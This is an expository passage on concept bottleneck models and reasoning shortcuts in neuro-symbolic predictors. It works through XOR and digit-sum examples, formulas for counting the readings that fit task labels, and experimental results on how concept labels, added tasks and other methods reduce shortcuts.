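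He tested the idea on CUB with only 22 concepts, comparing a leaky model that had 500 extra unnamed units alongside the concepts with an independently trained bottleneck that had very little leakage. The leaky model identified 73.3% of the birds and the independent bottleneck 47.6%, although they detected the concepts about equally well. Corrections also worked better in the leaky model. On average, 4.3 of the leaky model's five most important inputs for each species were the same as in the independent bottleneck, nearly as many as two independent bottlenecks share with each other (4.5). Without the added term, the overlap was only 2.0, and some leaky models hardly improved with corrections.

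This is good evidence that corrections can work despite leakage, but weaker evidence that each score measures the concept it is named after. Neither accuracy nor the choice of important inputs shows whether the "black wings" score depends on the wings. If the true values came from the species table, as they usually do on CUB, the test of corrections was also too easy. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be useful, but want researchers to identify the source of the extra accuracy before crediting it to the concepts.

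The 500 extra units matter most when someone is trying to remove a confound. Leaving water off the list of concepts would normally keep a bottleneck from using it directly, but a model with unnamed units can store the background in them. Espinosa Zarlenga grants that leakage may make such shortcuts easier to learn, and regards them as a general problem of neural networks. In a bottleneck, however, people can correct or reject only the concepts they can see, so they can't correct an unnamed unit that responds to water.

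## Tasks whose labels leave the concepts undetermined

The concept scores on CUB went wrong even though every photograph had concept labels. A *neuro-symbolic predictor* is trained on task labels alone. It has the same two parts as a concept bottleneck model, but the second part is a rule that people write by hand. For a self-driving car, the rule might be to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Such a rule is a concept judgement, since one statement applies to every image. If the rule were enough to teach the network the concepts, nobody would have to label them in each image.

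Task labels often don't determine the concepts. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) describe a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights. It still stops whenever it should, so its task accuracy is unaffected. But if someone reuses its concepts in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are people on the road. A *reasoning shortcut* is a wrong assignment of meanings that still yields correct task labels, and it can occur without any leakage.

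### Two hidden bits

Suppose each image shows two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1. The task label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. Annotators provide this label for every image but don't label the individual digits. All four combinations of digits occur in the training data.

A network might apply the same digit reader to each digit separately. The reader can identify 0 and 1 correctly, swap them, call both 0, or call both 1. The last two fail on images whose digits differ. Swapping works because two different digits are still different after both have changed. The correct and swapped readings therefore both fit the task labels perfectly, and no number of further task labels can distinguish them. A single concept label can, such as a label of 1 for the first digit in one image.

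Another network might read both digits together. It can then interpret each combination as any of the four, which makes $4^4=256$ possible readings.

| Digits shown | Task label | Readings that give the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 00 or 11 |
| 01 | 1 | 01 or 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 01 or 10 |
| 11 | 0 | 00 or 11 |

Each row allows two readings, and the choice in one row doesn't affect the others, so $2^4=16$ solutions fit. A concept label for an image of 01 settles only the second row and leaves 8 solutions. Labels for a second, third and fourth combination leave 4, 2 and 1. Labeling one digit per combination is enough, because the task label then determines the other. But if nobody annotates 11, the network can still read it as 00 every time.

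### Counting the solutions that fit

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a general formula for this count. Let $g$ be a true combination of concepts, such as 01, and let $S$ be the set of combinations that occur in the training data. The rule $\beta$ assigns a task label to every combination. A map $\alpha$ describes how a network reads the combinations, so $\alpha(01)=10$ if it swaps the digits, and $\mathcal A$ is the set of maps the network can learn. The number of solutions that fit is

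$$\big|\{\alpha\in\mathcal A:\ \beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{ for every } g\in S\}\big|$$

One of these is the correct reading, and the rest are reasoning shortcuts.

The formula assumes that the image determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the task label, and that the rule is correct. CUB violates the first assumption whenever a bird's legs are not visible. The formula also counts only networks that assign the same concepts to all images of a given combination. A network can instead mix several solutions, for example by giving 01 and 10 a probability of one half each. But for methods that apply the rule with probabilities, every such mixture consists of solutions already in the count, so a count of one rules out mixtures too.

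If every combination occurs and the network can learn any map, the count is easy to work out. When $M_y$ combinations share the label $y$, the network can read each of them as any of the $M_y$, so the total is

$$\prod_y M_y^{M_y}$$

The exclusive-or has two combinations of concept values per label, which gives $2^2\times2^2=16$ solutions. With only the concepts "pedestrian" and "red light", the driving rule has one combination for "go" and three for "stop", which gives $1\times3^3=27$ solutions, 26 of them wrong.

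If people label concept $i$ in the combination $g$, only maps with $\alpha_i(g)=g_i$ remain. Labelling both concepts in one of the "stop" combinations reduces the 27 solutions to 9, labelling them in a second leaves 3, and labelling them in the third leaves 1. The clear road needs no concept labels, because no other combination means "go". In the worst case, every combination shares its label with another, and people have to annotate all of them, up to $2^K$ for $K$ yes-or-no concepts.

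This worst case requires a network flexible enough to fit the annotated combinations and still get the rest wrong. Real networks often generalize to similar images, so fewer labels may be enough in practice, though this is not guaranteed.

### Correct sums from misread digits

The formula gives the number of wrong solutions but not how often training ends in one. Marconato and colleagues tested this by training networks on two tasks with every combination in the training data: the parity of three bits and the sum of two handwritten digits. They compared three ways of building the rule into training and, for each, collected 30 networks with a nearly perfect fit. None of the networks learned a shortcut when they processed each input separately, but when they could process the inputs together, all of them did on the parity task and 83% to 100% did on the sums.

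The count explains this result if the same reader handles every input. Swapping 0 and 1 in three bits changes the parity, so the swap that preserved the labels for two bits doesn't work for three. In the sums, pairs of equal digits determine how each digit must be read. If the reader gives two 4s the same value and their sum must be 8, that value must be 4.

Separate reading didn't help when the training images covered few combinations. In another experiment, the networks saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can exchange even and odd digits in a way that keeps all 16 sums correct. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. The last column shows the scores with an added penalty that encourages the network to use all ten digits about equally often.

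| How the rule enters training | Sums, task labels only | Digits, task labels only | Digits, with concept labels | Digits, with concept labels and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities (DeepProbLog) | 85.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 88.0 |
| Penalty for breaking the rule (semantic loss) | 99.3 | 0.2 | 21.5 | 41.5 |
| Degrees of truth (logic tensor networks) | 98.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 98.6 |

With task labels only, the second method got almost every sum right but almost every digit wrong. Adding concept labels made no difference to two of the three methods until the experimenters combined them with the penalty. The labels may have covered too few digits, or training may have settled on the wrong digits and never corrected them. The count can't distinguish these explanations, because it covers which solutions fit but not how training reaches one.

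Shortcuts also appeared on real driving scenes with 21 concepts. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for the car's actions and 39.4 for the concepts. Concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. A network trained on the concepts before seeing any task labels reached 60.3 on them, so most of the remaining errors probably have causes other than shortcuts. One is poor annotation, since the concepts needed for left turns were wrongly marked absent in many images.

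### When the model also learns the rule

An ordinary concept bottleneck model must also learn the rule that maps concepts to the task label. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extend the count to pairs of a reading $\alpha$ and a learned rule $\beta$. They accept a pair as correct if the reading only renames or reorders the concepts and the rule compensates, since a person can work out the names afterwards.

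The labels allow many more shortcuts when the model must also learn the rule. In the exclusive-or example with both digits read together, 168 pairs of a reading and a rule fit the labels. Eight of them only rename or reorder the digits, which leaves 160 shortcuts, compared with 15 when the rule is given. For the parity of the sum of two digits up to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts with a given rule and about 100,000 with a learned one. They also prove that if a task has no shortcuts, a model that fits its labels perfectly has the right concepts and the right rule. The proof assumes that the model gains nothing by spreading its probability over several readings.

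The experiments tested models without concept labels on three tasks. The models processed each digit or object separately. In the third task, a logical formula sorts pictures of simple objects into three classes. The table shows F1 scores in per cent for DeepProbLog, which was given the rule, and a concept bottleneck model, which had to learn it.

| Task | Rule given: task | Rule given: concepts | Rule learned: task | Rule learned: concepts |
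|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98 | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 99 | 43 | 90 | 9 |
| Class of a picture with several objects | 99 | 25 | 99 | 19 |

The sum task has no shortcuts under these conditions, and both models learned the digits without concept labels. On the other two tasks, the task score is just as high in most cases, but it doesn't measure whether the models learned the concepts.

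Even complete concept labels may not be enough when the model also learns the rule. In another test, the training data for the odd-or-even task contained no pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one. The bottleneck model scored 99 on pairs like those in training and 1 on the missing kind. It could have reduced each digit to 1 for odd and 0 for even, then subtracted the second from the first, which works for all the training pairs but gives −1 for the missing ones. With concept labels for all the training images, the score on the missing pairs rose only to 40. It reached 97 when the experimenters also trained the label predictor on the true digits, much as Koh and colleagues do in independent training.

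### Getting by with fewer concept labels

Concept labels are only one way to exclude wrong solutions. Marconato and colleagues' 2026 overview gives an example with two training images, one showing a 4 and a 5 with the task label 9, the other a 3 and a 2 with the task label 5. If the network uses the same classifier for every digit, ten readings fit the first image, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0, and six fit the second, which gives 60 solutions in total. The table shows how many remain with further information.

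| Added to the two sums | Solutions that fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Whether the first digit is larger than the second | 15 |
| The products, 20 and 6 | 4 |
| Both the comparison and the products | 1 |
| An image of two 5s with the sum 10 | 6 |
| The two 5s, and a 5 and a 3 with the sum 8 | 1 |

The second to fourth rows add tasks that use the same concepts. Exchanging 4 and 5 changes neither the sums nor the products, so the two tasks together still allow an incorrect reading, contrary to the overview's claim. A second task can still help a great deal. In the 2023 experiments, networks trained on three pairs of digits scored 0 on the concepts when they learned only the sums, 38 to 78 when they learned only the products, and 98 to 100 when they learned both. But each added task needs its own labels, and it isn't always obvious which task would help.

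The last two rows use only well-chosen task labels. Two 5s with the sum 10 determine how the network must read a 5, and therefore how it must read the 4 in the first image. A concept label for the 5 would have had the same effect. Someone who understands the rule can look for such examples before anyone labels a concept. For larger problems, the program countrss can estimate the number of shortcuts before training, because the count depends only on the rule, the available annotations and the kind of network.

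When concept labels are necessary, a group of networks can help choose them. A method called bears trains several networks to solve the task and encourages them to find different solutions. In the driving example, the networks would agree about green lights but disagree about pedestrians and red lights, so a person should label those. Five to ten networks were enough in practice. A single network's uncertainty is a poor guide because networks tend to be confident even about concepts they have learned wrongly. Marconato and colleagues report that labels chosen by disagreement worked better. However, agreement doesn't prove that the networks are right, since they may share a mistake.

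The network can also use a few labelled examples as reference points, assigning a concept to an image by the image's distance from the average of that concept's examples. If the concepts form separate clusters in the network's representation, one labelled example per concept can reduce the count as far as full concept labels would. This worked on digits and simple objects but not on the driving scenes, where the concepts are harder to separate.

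Requiring the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts takes no labels. This prevents the network from assigning the same concepts to two different combinations of digits, which reduces the 16 solutions for the exclusive-or to 4. The network can still swap 0 and 1, because it can reconstruct an image of a 1 from the concept 0. Reconstructing a street scene is also much harder than reconstructing a digit. In the tests by Bortolotti and colleagues, where the model had to learn the rule, adding this requirement did not improve the concepts.

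### Between one label and 9,216

How much annotation the task labels and the rule can save depends largely on how the network processes its input. An example is the parity of ten bits instead of two, with every combination in the training data.

| How the network reads the bits | Solutions that fit | Concept labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| One reader for all the bits | 2 | 1 |
| A separate reader for each bit | 512 | 9 |
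| All the bits together | $2^{9216}$ | 9,216 |

In the second row, an even number of readers can swap 0 and 1 without changing the parity, so a person has to check nine of the ten. In the last row, each of the 1,024 combinations needs nine labels, since the task label supplies the tenth bit. That makes 9,216 labels in the worst case, over 90% fewer than the 100,000 needed to label every bit in 10,000 images. With twenty bits there are over a million combinations, and complete concept labels for 10,000 images would leave nearly all of them undetermined.

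Task accuracy can reach 100% in all three rows without any concept labels, so it can't show whether those labels are still needed. To find out, someone has to label the concepts in some test images. A few images are enough to detect a network that swaps 0 and 1 everywhere, but a network that misreads only one rare combination will go undetected unless the labeled images include that combination.
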